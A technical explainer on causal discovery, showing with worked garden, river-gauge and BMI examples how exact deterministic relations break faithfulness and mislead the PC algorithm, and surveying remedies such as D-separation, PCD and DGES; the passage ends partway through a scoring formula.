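# Deterministic Dependencies in Causal Discovery and the Modeling of Agents

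## How causal discovery works and what it assumes

Causal discovery means working out which variables cause which from data, usually observational rather than experimental data. Researchers in genetics, epidemiology, climate science and psychology use it when experiments are too slow or too expensive. A single correlation is little help in identifying causes. *From Statistical to Causal Learning* (Schölkopf and von Kügelgen, 2022) gives the example that countries that eat more chocolate win more Nobel prizes per head, but the correlation alone is not enough to determine whether one causes the other or wealth causes both. Data on several variables is more useful because different causal arrangements produce different patterns of statistical independence, and a good method can use the observed pattern to rule out most of the arrangements.

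Inferring causes from patterns in data requires assumptions. One of them, faithfulness, generally fails when a variable is an exact function of others, as a total is of its items or a program's output is of its input. Such deterministic relations are common, and they are a particular problem when modeling agents, because an agent's decision may itself be the exact output of a computation.

### Graphs, equations and interventions

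Take four facts about a garden on a given day: the season (dry or wet), whether it rained, whether the sprinkler ran, and whether the lawn is wet in the evening. The season affects the rain. It also affects the sprinkler, which runs on a seasonal and somewhat unreliable timer. Rain and sprinkler both wet the lawn. A causal graph, which is a directed graph without cycles whose arrows stand for direct causal influence, puts this in two lines:

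- Season → Rain → Lawn
- Season → Sprinkler → Lawn

Season → Rain → Lawn is a chain. Rain ← Season → Sprinkler is a fork, in which Season is a common cause of Rain and Sprinkler. Rain → Lawn ← Sprinkler is a collider, in which both arrows point into Lawn. A variable's parents are its direct causes, and its descendants are all the variables that can be reached from it by following the arrows.

A structural causal model adds an equation for each variable. In Schölkopf and von Kügelgen's definition every variable takes its value from a function of its parents and a noise term of its own, which stands for whatever nobody measured:

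- Season := U₁
- Rain := f(Season, U₂)
- Sprinkler := g(Season, U₃)
- Lawn := h(Rain, Sprinkler, U₄)

U₃ represents the timer's faults, and U₄ represents dew and the neighbour's hose. The functions are deterministic, so all the randomness comes from the noise terms, which are assumed to be independent of one another in the standard setting. The sign ":=" marks an assignment. Rain affects the lawn, and rearranging the formula to solve for rain would not make the lawn a cause of rain.

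An intervention replaces one of these assignments with a constant and leaves the rest alone. This differs from observing the same value. Suppose half of all days fall in the dry season, rain falls on 10% of dry-season days and 60% of wet-season days, and the sprinkler runs on 80% of dry-season days and 10% of wet-season days. Someone who sees the sprinkler running can infer that it is probably the dry season, and the chance of rain that day is about 16%. Someone who switches the sprinkler on by hand cuts the arrow from season to sprinkler, so they learn nothing about the season and the chance of rain stays at its yearly average of 35%.

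### From graphs to independences

Two variables are independent if learning one leaves the probabilities of the other unchanged. They are conditionally independent given a third variable if this holds once the third is known. For example, rain and sprinkler are dependent over the whole year, because dry-season days tend to have the sprinkler on and no rain, but they are independent given the season.

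The rule for reading such facts off a graph is d-separation. Ramsey, Spirtes and Zhang (2012), in *Adjacency-Faithfulness and Conservative Causal Inference*, state it in terms of paths, where a path may run along arrows in either direction. Given a set of known variables, a path is open if both of these hold:

- no variable on the path belongs to the known set, colliders aside;
- every collider on the path belongs to the known set or has a descendant in it.

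A set of known variables d-separates two others if it leaves no path between them open. Knowing the middle variable of a chain or a fork closes the path, while knowing the middle variable of a collider opens it. For example, rain and a sprinkler can both wet a lawn. If the lawn is wet and it has not rained, the sprinkler becomes the more likely explanation, so knowing about the lawn makes rain and the sprinkler informative about each other.

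The garden has exactly two separations between pairs of variables. Season separates rain from sprinkler, and rain and sprinkler together separate season from lawn. Rain alone does not separate season from lawn, because the path through the sprinkler stays open.

Two assumptions connect these separations to data. The first, the Markov condition, requires every separation in the graph to hold as an independence in the data. Equivalently, each variable is independent of its non-descendants given its parents. This rules out dependence that the arrows cannot explain. If rain and sprinkler remained correlated within each season, the graph would be missing something, perhaps a rain sensor on the sprinkler or a common cause. In an example from *Methods for Causal Inference* (Khamseh, 2025), yellow teeth and lung cancer seem to need an arrow between them until smoking is added to the graph. An acyclic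 structural causal model with independent noise terms always satisfies the Markov condition.

Faithfulness, the converse, requires every independence in the data to correspond to a separation in the graph, which rules out independence by coincidence. In the garden example, suppose the lawn is wet on 95% of days with rain, sprinkling or both, and on 5% of other days. With the numbers above, the lawn is wet on about 79% of dry-season days and 63% of wet-season days. If the timer is turned down so that the sprinkler runs on 60% of dry-season days, the two figures become equal, at 63%. Season still influences the lawn by two routes, but their effects cancel, so the data contain an independence that the graph does not imply.

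### The PC algorithm

The best-known discovery method is the PC algorithm, named after Peter Spirtes and Clark Glymour. It assumes the Markov condition, faithfulness and no hidden common causes. It runs as follows on the garden data, with the timer back at 80% and enough days to make every independence test correct.

1. Link every pair of variables, without arrowheads. The garden has six links.
2. Look for pairs that are independent with nothing else known, then with one other variable known, then two, and so on. On finding such a set, delete the link and keep a record of the set. No pair in the garden is independent outright. Knowing the season makes rain and sprinkler independent, so that link goes. Knowing rain and sprinkler makes season and lawn independent, so that one goes too.
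3. For each trio in which both ends link to the middle but not to each other, check the recorded set for the ends. If the middle variable is absent from it, the trio is a collider. The set for rain and sprinkler was {season}. Lawn is absent from it, so the arrows run from rain and sprinkler into the lawn.
4. Orient any remaining link whose direction would otherwise create a new collider or a cycle. In the garden this step does nothing.

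PC leaves the links between season and rain and between season and sprinkler undirected, and no further independence test could orient them. Season may be the common cause of rain and sprinkler, the middle of a chain from rain to sprinkler, or the middle of a chain from sprinkler to rain. These three graphs imply the same independences, so they form a Markov equivalence class. Two graphs belong to the same class exactly when they have the same links and the same colliders with unlinked ends. PC recovers the class, but choosing a graph within it requires outside knowledge, such as the fact that sprinklers do not cause the dry season.

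Ramsey and colleagues split faithfulness according to the step that depends on it. Deleting links requires that directly connected variables stay dependent whatever other variables one conditions on, and orienting colliders requires more. With the timer at 60%, season and lawn are independent without conditioning on anything, so PC deletes their link and records the empty set as separating them. Because rain is not in that set, PC treats it as a collider and draws an arrow from lawn to rain. This conflicts with the arrow from rain to lawn that PC draws because of the sprinkler. Ramsey and colleagues' variant, conservative PC, searches for all the separating sets near the trio of season, rain and lawn, and marks the trio as ambiguous because some of those sets contain rain and others do not. It must still assume the condition for deleting links, which exact relations violate.

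Score-based search gives each candidate graph a score for how well it fits the data, minus a penalty for complexity, and looks for the graph with the best score. A common choice is the Bayesian information criterion, which takes the log-likelihood of the best-fitting model and subtracts (k/2)·log m, for k parameters and m data points. The tutorial *Causal discovery methods in psychological research* warns that one wrong independence test in PC can affect the whole graph. Score-based search avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on any single test. However, five variables allow 29,281 acyclic graphs and ten allow more than 4 × 10¹⁸, so most programs search greedily.

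When the Markov condition and faithfulness both hold, the graph is a perfect map of the distribution, meaning that its separations match the independences exactly. PC needs somewhat weaker conditions, which Teh, Sadeghi and Soo (2024) identify exactly in *A General Framework on Conditions for Constraint-based Causal Learning*. They also show that the sparsest Markov representation assumption is the weakest that works for algorithms whose output is minimal in any of the usual senses. Under this assumption, the true equivalence class is the only one with the fewest edges among those satisfying the Markov condition.

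### Why faithfulness looked safe

The usual reason for assuming that causes do not cancel is that cancellation requires an unlikely numerical coincidence. Nine probabilities describe the garden: one for the season, two each for rain and sprinkler, and four for the lawn. Season and lawn are independent only if those nine satisfy a particular equation. With the other probabilities fixed, they satisfy it when the timer is set to 60%, but not at 59% or 61%.

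*Strong completeness and faithfulness in Bayesian networks* (Meek, 2013; first published in 1995) proved this for variables with finitely many values. An independence that the graph does not imply holds only where some polynomial in the parameters equals zero. A polynomial that is not zero everywhere equals zero only on a set of zero volume, like a surface inside a cube. A graph has finitely many possible extra independences, so these sets together still have zero volume. Parameters drawn from any smooth distribution therefore give an unfaithful result with probability zero. Spirtes and colleagues had already proved the same for linear models with Gaussian noise. *Are Bayesian networks typically faithful?* (Boeken, Forré and Mooij, 2024) points out that Meek's original proof relied on a property that binary variables do not always have, and that Meek repaired it in 1998. The paper also extends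 the result well beyond discrete and linear Gaussian models. Among all distributions that satisfy the Markov condition for a given graph, the unfaithful ones are nowhere dense, which means roughly that they never fill a region, however small.

One objection is that some systems are designed to make causal effects cancel. In Khamseh's example, a thermostat is meant to make indoor temperature independent of the weather outside. Similarly, a gardener who wanted an evenly watered lawn would aim for exactly the 60% setting.

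Another objection is that in a finite sample, a nearly exact cancellation looks exact. Meek already suspected that these near-violations were the more interesting problem. *Geometry of the faithfulness assumption in causal inference* (Uhler, Raskutti and colleagues, 2013) measures how common they are. It studies strong faithfulness, a condition for Gaussian models under which every correlation that the graph does not force to zero, including those that remain after conditioning, must exceed some threshold λ in size. Models close to a surface of exact cancellation violate this condition too, so the violations fill a positive volume of the parameter space. Three fully connected variables already give six such surfaces, some of them curved, and the number grows with the graph. Even for sparse graphs of ten variables with two neighbours each on average, and λ as low as 0.01, the share of models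 that fail can be surprisingly large. PC's guarantee of uniform reliability needs λ to be well above 1/√n for a sample of size n, so even with ten thousand observations λ must be well above 0.01.

### Why exact relations escape the argument

Structural causal models consist of deterministic functions, but noise keeps these functions from causing problems for causal discovery. For example, the sprinkler is an exact function of the season and U₃ together, but U₃ is unobserved, so the season alone doesn't determine the sprinkler's state. As long as every variable has its own noise that makes a real difference, no measured variable can be computed from the others.

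If a perfect timer runs the sprinkler on every dry-season day and on no other day, U₃ no longer has any effect. Once the season is known, the sprinkler's state is constant, and a constant is independent of everything, including the lawn. PC therefore deletes the arrow from the sprinkler to the lawn, even though that arrow exists. Unlike the cancellation at 60%, this independence holds whatever the chance of rain and however the lawn responds to water, so changing the other seven probabilities will not remove it.

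The measure-zero theorems do not help when some variables are exact functions of others. In the Gaussian case, Boeken and colleagues' account of the parameters makes every noise variance strictly positive, so models with exact relations fall outside the theorem's scope. In the discrete case, the theorem covers these models, which lie on the boundary where some probabilities are exactly 0 or 1. That boundary has zero volume, but this is a reason to doubt that such models occur only if something like a random draw set the parameters. The rule that a mean is the sum of its terms divided by their number was not set that way. In *Factored space models*, Garrabrant, Wache and colleagues (2024) note that such rules occur in mathematics, the equations of physics, computer programs, and any model that describes a system at two levels of detail, as when the temperature of a gas is a function of the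 energies of its particles. They show that there is generally no perfect map for variables related in this way.

A timer that fails at random one day in a million would satisfy faithfulness, unlike a perfect timer. But no realistic record of the garden could distinguish the two, and PC would go wrong just as badly with the nearly perfect one. Nearly deterministic relations also arise without any design. According to *Causal discovery on vector-valued variables and consistency-guided aggregation* (2025), they can be expected among measurements at neighbouring points of a grid, as in climate data.

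Finally, suppose a small program replaces the timer. It reads a soil sensor and a forecast, estimates how dry the lawn will be by evening, compares the estimate with a threshold, and opens or shuts the valve. Someone who doesn't know how the program works records all these quantities for a year. Apart from the weather and the soil, nearly every variable in the record is an exact function of others in it. Which variable is the decision, which are only steps in computing it, and which belong to the world the decision is about?

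## A variable and its exact summary: how one exact link misleads the search

Three variables are enough for an exact relation to mislead the PC algorithm. Suppose a river gauge shows a level X of 0, 1, 2 or 3, each on a quarter of all nights. A warning lamp Y that never fails is on (Y = 1) when X is at least 2 and off (Y = 0) otherwise. A watchman who can see the lamp but not the gauge logs the lamp's state, and his entry Z is correct with probability 0.9. The causal graph is X → Y → Z.

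| Level X | Lamp Y | Chance that Z = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.9 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.9 |

Write A ⊥ B | C for "A and B are independent given C". Two such independences hold here:

- X ⊥ Z | Y. When the lamp is dark, the chance of Z = 1 is 0.1 whether the level is 0 or 1. When the lamp is lit, it is 0.9 whether the level is 2 or 3. The graph implies this independence, because Y is the middle of a chain.
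- Y ⊥ Z | X. At any given level the lamp has only one possible state, so this independence arises in the same way as the one caused by the garden's perfect timer. The graph does not imply this independence, because an arrow runs directly from Y to Z.

The log still depends heavily on the lamp. Z equals 1 on half of all nights, so its entropy is one bit. Knowing the lamp's state reduces this to −0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1 ≈ 0.47 bits, so Y and Z share about 0.53 bits. X and Z share the same amount, since X fixes Y.

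### PC on the three variables

Given perfect independence tests, PC proceeds as follows.

1. It links all three pairs: X – Y, X – Z and Y – Z.
2. It tests each pair with nothing known. All three pairs are dependent, so every link stays.
3. It tests each pair given the remaining variable. X and Y are still dependent given Z, so their link stays. X and Z are independent given Y, so PC deletes X – Z. Y and Z are independent given X, so PC deletes Y – Z.
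4. It looks for colliders. A collider needs two links that meet, and only X – Y is left, so that link stays undirected.

The output is X – Y, with Z unconnected. PC correctly deletes X – Z but wrongly deletes Y – Z. Changing the order of the tests would not help, because PC takes its conditioning variables from the current neighbours of the pair. Since the edge X – Y remains, X is available when PC tests Y against Z, and Y is available when it tests X against Z.

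This is worse than a missing arrowhead or a wrong direction. A graph in which Z has no links implies that the log is independent of both the lamp and the river, but it shares 0.53 bits with each. The output therefore violates even the Markov condition, and more data will not correct it. Deleting only one of the two links would have left either X – Y – Z or Y – X – Z, both of which satisfy the Markov condition.

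### Why no causal graph fits

A cleverer search could avoid PC's mistake, but it could not find a perfect map, because there isn't one. Garrabrant and colleagues prove this for a list of numbers, its mean, and a noisy copy of the mean, and their proof carries over to the gauge, the lamp and the log. It uses a rule called the intersection axiom. In words, if Z is independent of X given Y, and independent of Y given X, then Z is independent of X and Y taken together. In symbols:

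(X ⊥ Z | Y) and (Y ⊥ Z | X) ⇒ (X, Y) ⊥ Z

Separations in a causal graph always obey this rule. To see why, suppose some path from Z to X or Y is open when nothing is known. Such a path contains no colliders. If it reaches X first, the stretch from Z to X has no colliders and does not pass through Y. That stretch is therefore still open when Y is known, so Y does not separate X from Z. The same argument works if the path reaches Y first.

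No graph is a perfect map for the river example. In a perfect map, separations match independences, so Y would separate X from Z, and X would separate Y from Z. By the intersection axiom, Z would then be separated from both X and Y without conditioning on anything, and so would be independent of both. But Z and Y share 0.53 bits of information. Adding hidden variables does not help, because the argument about paths holds however many other nodes lie on them.

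Probability distributions do not always obey the axiom. *Conditional Independence and Its Representations* (Pearl, Geiger and Verma, 1989) guarantees it only for strictly positive distributions, in which every combination of values has some chance of occurring. In the river example, X ⊥ Z | Y means that the chance of Z = 1 depends only on the lamp, and Y ⊥ Z | X means that it depends only on the level. So any two combinations of level and lamp that can occur must give the same chance if they share a level or a lamp state. If all eight combinations could occur, a chain of such pairs would connect any two of them, and the chance would have to be the same throughout. But only four occur, and the two with a dark lamp share neither a level nor a lamp state with the two with a lit one. The chance can therefore be 0.1 in one pair and 0.9 in the other.

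### When an exact relation does no harm

Li, Dai and colleagues (2024), in *On Causal Discovery in the Presence of Deterministic Relations*, write that faithfulness is "always violated" when such relations are present. This is true of their example, the chain X → Y → Z, and more generally whenever an exactly determined variable has a measured effect, since the variable is constant once its parents are known.

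But "always" is too strong as a general claim. Without the watchman, only the gauge and the lamp remain. They are dependent and there is no third variable to condition on, so the graph X → Y is a perfect map.

An exact sum can be harmless too. Let two tributaries have independent flows A and B, and let C = A + B be the flow where they have joined. The graph A → C ← B implies only that A and B are independent, and every other test finds dependence. For a given C, for example, a higher A means a lower B. PC recovers both arrow directions because A and B are independent without conditioning on C, which identifies C as a collider. Faithfulness fails once a further variable depends on the sum. In one of Li and colleagues' examples, a fourth variable depends on the sum and one of its terms, but is independent of the sum given both terms.

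Some exact relations violate faithfulness even when no other variables are attached. For example, when two fair coins are tossed and a third variable records whether they match, the match is independent of each coin separately, although the two coins together determine it. PC deletes all three links in its first round of tests. This violation depends on a numerical coincidence, and it disappears if both coins are slightly biased, because the match then depends on each of them.

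A third variable is also harmless if it depends on the full detail of X. Suppose a fisherman reads the gauge, and his chance of going out differs at each of the four levels. Then Y ← X → Fisherman is a perfect map, and nobody uses the lamp's summary.

### Non-deterministic faithfulness

If exact relations violate faithfulness only in certain ways, a search could assume faithfulness everywhere else. Clark Glymour, one of the two people PC is named after, proposed an assumption of this kind, called non-deterministic faithfulness. As Li and colleagues state it, whenever A ⊥ B | K for two variables A and B and a known set K, at least one of these must hold:

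- K d-separates A and B in the graph;
- K fixes A or fixes B;
- K fixes some other set that d-separates A and B.

Under ordinary faithfulness, two variables are independent given K only if K itself d-separates them. The lamp and the log are independent given the level because the level determines the lamp, one of the pair. K can also determine a set that separates the pair. If a second watchman also logs the lamp, with occasional mistakes, the lamp d-separates the two logs. The gauge does not d-separate them, but it determines the lamp, so the logs are also independent given the gauge.

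With the second watchman, PC can keep a false link as well as lose a true one. Suppose PC has already deleted the links from each log to the gauge and the lamp. Each log's only remaining neighbour is then the other log, so PC has no variables left to condition on and keeps the false link between them.

In the original example, Glymour's assumption is enough to correct the search. A program that knows that X determines Y can disregard the test of whether Y and Z are independent given X. It then deletes only the edge X – Z and returns X – Y – Z, which is the correct equivalence class.

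But this success depends on the watchman using the lamp. Suppose instead that he never looks at it. He reads the gauge himself and records whether the level is at least 2, making a mistake one time in ten. The graph is now Y ← X → Z, yet every number in the table stays the same. The independence X ⊥ Z | Y no longer meets any of the three conditions, because the lamp does not d-separate the gauge and the log and does not determine either of them. Glymour's assumption therefore excludes this graph, and a search that relies on it will lead to the wrong conclusion that the watchman uses the lamp. Counting links cannot distinguish the graphs either, since both have two. The same ambiguity will matter when X is an agent's observation, Y its action and Z the outcome.

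*Causal discovery for time series from multiple datasets with latent contexts* (Günther, Ninad and Runge, 2023) deals with a practical version of this problem. It pools measurements such as runoff from several river catchments, which differ in known ways, such as altitude, and in ways nobody measured. To account for the unmeasured differences, it adds a label that identifies the catchment. The label determines the altitude, so conditioning on it would make altitude look irrelevant to runoff. The algorithm therefore learns the links from known features like altitude first, then looks for links from the label, given the features it has already found to matter. The method also assumes that the label cannot be recovered from the features. If every catchment had a different altitude, altitude would identify the catchment and could account for the unmeasured differences just as the label does.

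### D-separation

Another approach keeps the graph but changes the rule for reading it. Dan Geiger, Thomas Verma and Judea Pearl published the standard version in 1990 under the name D-separation, with a capital D. Geiger and Pearl (2013), in *On the Logic of Causal Models*, a paper first published in 1988, had used the name ID-separation. The graph now also records which variables are exact functions of their parents. Given a known set K, the rule enlarges it:

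1. Start with K.
2. Add every exact variable whose parents all belong to the set.
3. Repeat until the set stops growing.

*Bayes-Ball* (2013) calls the added variables "effectively observed". In the 1990 definition, a path is closed if d-separation closes it or if one of its ends or forks is in the enlarged set. Mooij (2026), in *Causal Reasoning with Bipartite Graphical Causal Models*, proves that this is equivalent to ordinary d-separation with the enlarged set in place of K, provided that a path also counts as closed when one of its ends is in that set.

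The original definition of D-separation covers Garrabrant and colleagues' example of the list, its mean and the noisy copy, although they write that even D-separation does not. When the list X is known, the mean Y joins the enlarged set because all of its parents are in X. The only path from Y to the copy Z is Y → Z, which is closed because Y, one of its ends, is in that set. X therefore D-separates Y from Z. The definition that Pearl and colleagues gave in 1989 gives the same answer, since it requires that no node on an open path be functionally determined by the known set.

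A more general reason is that Pearl and colleagues build a graph from a list of independence statements. For an exact variable, the list includes the statement that the variable is independent of every other variable given its parents. For the mean, this is the same independence that D-separation is supposed to miss.

The disagreement may come from reading the rule as applying only to nodes inside a path. The usual illustrations have that form. In *Exploiting Functional Dependencies in Qualitative Probabilistic Reasoning* (2013), for instance, a node w lies between x and y, and once z fixes w, x no longer gives any information about y. The disagreement may also arise because textbook d-separation requires that the known set not overlap with the pair in question. If Y joins the known set, it is unclear how to ask about Y.

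D-separation reproduces the river example exactly, giving only the independences X ⊥ Z | Y and Y ⊥ Z | X. This is consistent with the proof that no perfect map exists, because that proof concerns ordinary d-separation. Any criterion that describes this distribution exactly must violate the intersection axiom, and D-separation does.

It is incomplete elsewhere, because it passes information only from parents to children. Two examples show the gap:

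- Rain R raises the river level X, and a second scale on the gauge shows T = 3 − X. Anyone who reads T knows X, so R and X are independent given T. But T is a child of X, and knowing a child never adds its parent to the enlarged set. The arrow R → X stays open, and D-separation misses the independence.
- A mill's output M depends on the flow A of one tributary, with some noise. Given the other flow B and the total C, A must equal C − B, so A and M are independent given B and C. D-separation misses this too, because it cannot solve the sum backwards.

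Both independences hold whatever the probabilities are. They do not contradict the theorem that D-separation is complete, because that theorem is about what follows from the list of statements. *Causal Networks* (2013) describes the rule as complete "with respect to the input protocol". The list includes the fact that T is a function of X, but not that the function is one-to-one. Glymour's assumption covers both examples because it takes into account any set that determines a variable, whether or not the set contains that variable's parents.

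Garrabrant and colleagues' broader point, that variables can be independent without being D-separated, is also correct for a different kind of case. Let E record whether the river level X is odd or even. The lamp Y and E are both exact functions of X, yet they are independent because each of their four combinations has probability 1/4. The path Y ← X → E is open when nothing is known, and D-separation cannot close it because the enlarged set is empty.

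Unlike the scale and mill examples, this one depends on the probabilities. If p₀ to p₃ are the probabilities of the four levels, the lamp and E are independent only if p₀p₃ = p₁p₂. For a river, this equality would be a coincidence, but if two separate coin flips had produced X, the equality would follow from that process. Factored spaces are designed to represent this difference.

### Nearly exact relations and warning signs

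If the lamp failed at random on one night in a thousand, all eight combinations of level and lamp could occur, and X → Y → Z would be a perfect map. But as with the garden's nearly perfect timer, this would hardly help PC, because three years of logs would contain only about one night on which the lamp doesn't match the gauge.

Faltenbacher, Wahl and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Incoherency Scores for Constraint-based Causal Discovery Algorithms*, simulated a nearly exact chain P → Q → R. Each variable after P is ten times the one before it, plus Gaussian noise with variance 1. The correlation between P and Q is about 0.995. But R is almost a perfect copy of Q, so conditioning on R leaves little variation in Q for P to explain, and their correlation falls to about 0.1. A test on 50 observations usually cannot distinguish that from zero. PC then wrongly deletes P – Q and correctly deletes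 P – R, which leaves P with no links.

*Causal discovery on vector-valued variables and consistency-guided aggregation* proposes treating a whole grid as a single variable when neighbouring points hold near-copies of each other, so that no test conditions on one point while testing its neighbour. However, independence tests are much less reliable on variables with many dimensions.

A user can check whether PC's output agrees with its own tests without knowing the true graph. Faltenbacher and colleagues compare every statement that PC tested with the graph it returned. A statement is Markov incoherent if the variables tested as dependent but the graph separates them. It is faithfulness incoherent if they tested as independent but the graph connects them. The simplest version of the coherency score is the share of tested statements with neither problem. Computing this score requires no new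 data or tests.

PC ran six tests on the gauge, the lamp and the log. Two of them showed that the log is marginally dependent on the gauge and on the lamp, but the final graph separates both pairs. The graph therefore contradicts two of the six tests, and its score is 4/6, or about 0.67. This score is the same at any sample size, as long as the tests are correct.

In the simulated chain, the average score over 100 runs rose from 0.70 at 50 observations to 0.74 at 100, 0.97 at 1,000 and 1.0 at 10,000. In another simulation, two causal effects cancelled exactly, and the score stayed near 0.88 from 10 observations to 1,000. A low score that doesn't change as data accumulate is therefore some evidence that an assumption is violated, rather than that the sample is too small.

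It is not strong evidence, because nearly exact relations can take a very large number of observations to resolve. When Faltenbacher and colleagues added a fourth variable to the chain, the average score was still only 0.81 at 10,000 observations. In that chain, the first and third variables have a correlation of only about 0.01 given the fourth, which is usually too small to detect even with 10,000 observations. We also can't tell from a low score whether the log depends on the lamp or directly on the gauge.

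A perfect score guarantees even less. Faltenbacher and colleagues prove that the check misses an error exactly when some distribution fits all the test results and is both Markov and faithful to the wrong graph. The two fair coins and their match are such a case. PC finds all three pairs independent, deletes every link and stops. Three independent variables would have produced the same results, so the empty graph scores 1.0. PC does not test whether any two of the variables determine the third, although such a test would reveal the relation.

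## Height, weight and body mass index: searches that detect exact relations

Body mass index (BMI) is weight in kilograms divided by the square of height in metres. Suppose a clinic records the height, weight and BMI of its adult patients, and whether the doctor referred each of them to a dietitian. Height influences weight. The doctor looks only at the BMI on the chart, and sometimes makes an exception. The causal graph is:

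- Height → Weight
- Height → BMI ← Weight
- BMI → Referral

Height, weight and BMI form a deterministic cluster, a set of variables linked by exact relations. Any two determine the third, since weight equals BMI times height squared. PC leaves the referral without links for the same reason that it removed the link between the watchman's log and the lamp. Several programs keep the causal graph but also check whether some variables determine another, which PC does not do.

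### Repairs to PC

The simplest repair is to drop the determined variable before the search starts. Without BMI, PC links the referral to both height and weight, which describes the data correctly but omits the fact that the doctor needs only one number. Mabrouk, Gonzales and colleagues (2014), in *An Efficient Bayesian Network Structure Learning Algorithm*, add that dropping variables can make the tests impractical. Suppose ten yes-or-no items determine a yes-or-no result, and an outcome depends on that result and two other yes-or-no variables. A test that includes the result needs a table with 16 cells. Without the result, the table has 8,192 cells, nearly all of which would be empty in most data sets. The data also give no reason to drop BMI instead of weight, and dropping weight would keep the link from BMI to the referral.

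Glymour's variant of PC, called PCD in the Tetrad software, keeps all the variables but disregards some of the independence tests. As Casini and Baumgartner (2023) describe it in *The PC Algorithm and the Inference to Constitution*, PCD deletes a link between two variables only if conditioning on some set of other variables makes them independent without determining either one. If every set that separates them determines one of the two, PCD keeps the link and marks it with a question mark. This gives the right answer in the clinic example. Height and weight determine BMI, so PCD keeps the link between BMI and the referral, with a question mark. Knowing BMI makes height and weight irrelevant to the referral but leaves all three uncertain, so PCD deletes their links to the referral.

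PCD's result is correct here only because the doctor bases the referral on BMI. Suppose the outcome were instead wear on the knees, and height and weight both affected the knees, but only through the ratio of weight to height squared. BMI itself would then have no effect on the knees. The independences would be the same as before, so PCD would delete the two true links and attach the wear to BMI. Casini and Baumgartner raise this objection with an amplifier whose total gain is the sum of two transistors' gains. They point out that the error is undetectable because the resulting graph satisfies the Markov condition.

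The manual page for Tetrad's *PCD* warns of a different symptom, large groups of variables with spurious links between them. The cause is probably the choice of test. Fisher's Z, a common test for continuous data, relies on partial correlations. When the variables conditioned on determine one of the two being tested, the partial correlation formula divides by zero, and Casini and Baumgartner explain that an independence can then look like a perfect correlation. PC with Fisher's Z may therefore add links around an exact relation, where PC with perfect tests would lose them.

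Luo, in *Learning Bayesian Networks in Semi-deterministic Systems*, takes a similar approach to Glymour's. The program first mines the data for exact rules, then links two variables if they stay dependent given every set that fixes neither of them. This can leave too many links. Suppose the clinic also records sex, which affects height and weight, and affects BMI only through them. Height and weight separate sex from BMI, but they also fix BMI, so the program skips that set and keeps a false link between sex and BMI. Mabrouk and colleagues give the same counterexample in abstract form. Li and colleagues write that none of these earlier methods has an identifiability guarantee, which is a little unfair to Luo, who states a sufficient condition for recovering the graph. Glymour and Ramsey, in *How to Discover Composition with the PC Algorithm*, describe Luo's modification as working "under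 assumptions", which must exclude cases like this one.

Lemeire and colleagues (2012) look for variables that can stand in for each other. Whenever a test finds an independence, their program checks whether two variables are both informative about a third, and whether each becomes uninformative once the other is known. The river gauge and the lamp pass this check with respect to the log, so the program keeps both linked to it. One of these links is unnecessary, but PC makes the mistake of deleting both. Mabrouk and colleagues report that in practice the independence tests often miss such pairs.

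Their own program computes a conditional entropy, the uncertainty left in one variable once a given set of variables is known. If this is zero, or below a threshold, the program treats the set as determining the variable and disregards the test. A clean-up step then removes links like the one between sex and BMI. If a set determines a variable, the program deletes the link between that variable and any outside variable that is linked to every member of the set.

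Mabrouk and colleagues prove that this deletion is safe, meaning that the remaining graph can still represent the distribution. That is enough for reconstructing nuclear accidents from partial sensor readings, which is their purpose, but not for finding causes. Suppose the doctor considers both BMI and height, making more exceptions for tall patients. The referral then keeps its links to all three body measurements until the clean-up step, which deletes the link to BMI and leaves those to height and weight. The proof also assumes that whenever a set of variables determines another variable, the members of the set are that variable's parents. This cannot hold in general for BMI, height and weight, because any two of them determine the third and the arrows would form a cycle, so someone has to tell the program which one is computed from the others.

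### Searching for the sparsest graph

Score-based search can depend on faithfulness too. Greedy equivalence search (GES) starts with no links and repeatedly adds the one that improves the score most. When no addition improves the score, it removes links until no removal improves it either. The proof that GES reaches the true equivalence class assumes faithfulness. Exact search instead uses dynamic programming or the path-finding algorithm A* to find the best-scoring graph. It needs only the sparsest Markov representation assumption.

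With enough data, a suitable score ranks any graph that satisfies the Markov condition above any graph that violates it. Among the graphs that satisfy it, the one with the fewest links scores highest. Exact search therefore returns a sparsest graph that satisfies the Markov condition, and this graph is guaranteed to belong to the true class only if no other class that satisfies the condition has as few links. Ng and colleagues proved this in 2021 for linear models with the Bayesian information criterion. Li and colleagues extend it to nonlinear models with a more flexible score, under some technical conditions. *An extensive simulation study evaluating the interaction of resampling techniques* (2025) notes that the true class is always the sparsest when faithfulness holds, so assuming a unique sparsest class is weaker than assuming faithfulness.

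It holds in the clinic example. Conditioning on any one of height, weight and BMI leaves the other two dependent, so each pair needs a link. The referral needs at least one more link, and a single link to BMI is enough. A single link to height or weight is not, because neither carries all the information that BMI has about the referral. The sparsest class therefore has the four correct links, but it does not determine their directions or identify BMI as the quantity computed from the other two.

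The main drawback of exact search is that its running time grows very quickly with the number of variables, even though it does not score every possible graph one by one.

### Determinism-aware Greedy Equivalent Search

Li and colleagues reduce this computation by using exact search only around the exact relations. Their method, Determinism-aware Greedy Equivalent Search (DGES), has three phases.

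DGES finds deterministic clusters by predicting each variable from all the others. If the prediction leaves no error, the variable belongs to a deterministic cluster. DGES then looks within the cluster for minimal sets, first testing whether one variable determines another, then whether two do, and so on. In the clinic data, it finds {height, weight, BMI}. If a cluster has 20 variables, this search can require about ten million regressions.

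With real data the error is never exactly zero, so DGES uses a threshold of 0.001 on a measure of the leftover variance. This helps because charts usually round BMI to one decimal place. But the threshold could also produce false clusters, because the nonlinear version of the test uses a very flexible regression with almost no regularization, which can fit noise closely when there are many predictors and few observations.

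DGES next runs a modified version of the greedy search GES on all the variables, with a bias towards links. If DGES is considering X as a further parent of Y, and Y's current parents determine either X or Y, then X and Y are automatically independent given those parents. DGES ignores this independence and adds or keeps the link. The resulting graph should satisfy the Markov condition, but it may have superfluous links.

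**Exact search near the clusters.** The last phase removes those links by running an exact search on the clusters and their neighbours. Greedy search could not remove them alone. In Li and colleagues' example, three variables determine a fourth. Suppose the fourth is weight, the sum of fat, muscle and other tissue, and that the energy a person burns at rest depends on muscle and other tissue, by different amounts per kilogram. Greedy search may first link energy to weight, which carries information about both muscle and other tissue. It may then add links to fat and muscle, which together with weight give the amount of other tissue by subtraction. It then stops, because deleting any of the three links would lose information. Exact search finds the solution with two links, to muscle and other tissue.

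The score also needs a correction. For a linear model with Gaussian noise, let σ² be the variance left over when one predicts a variable from its k parents, and let m be the number of observations. The variable's contribution to the score is, up to constants,

−(m/2)(1 + log σ²) − λ k log m,

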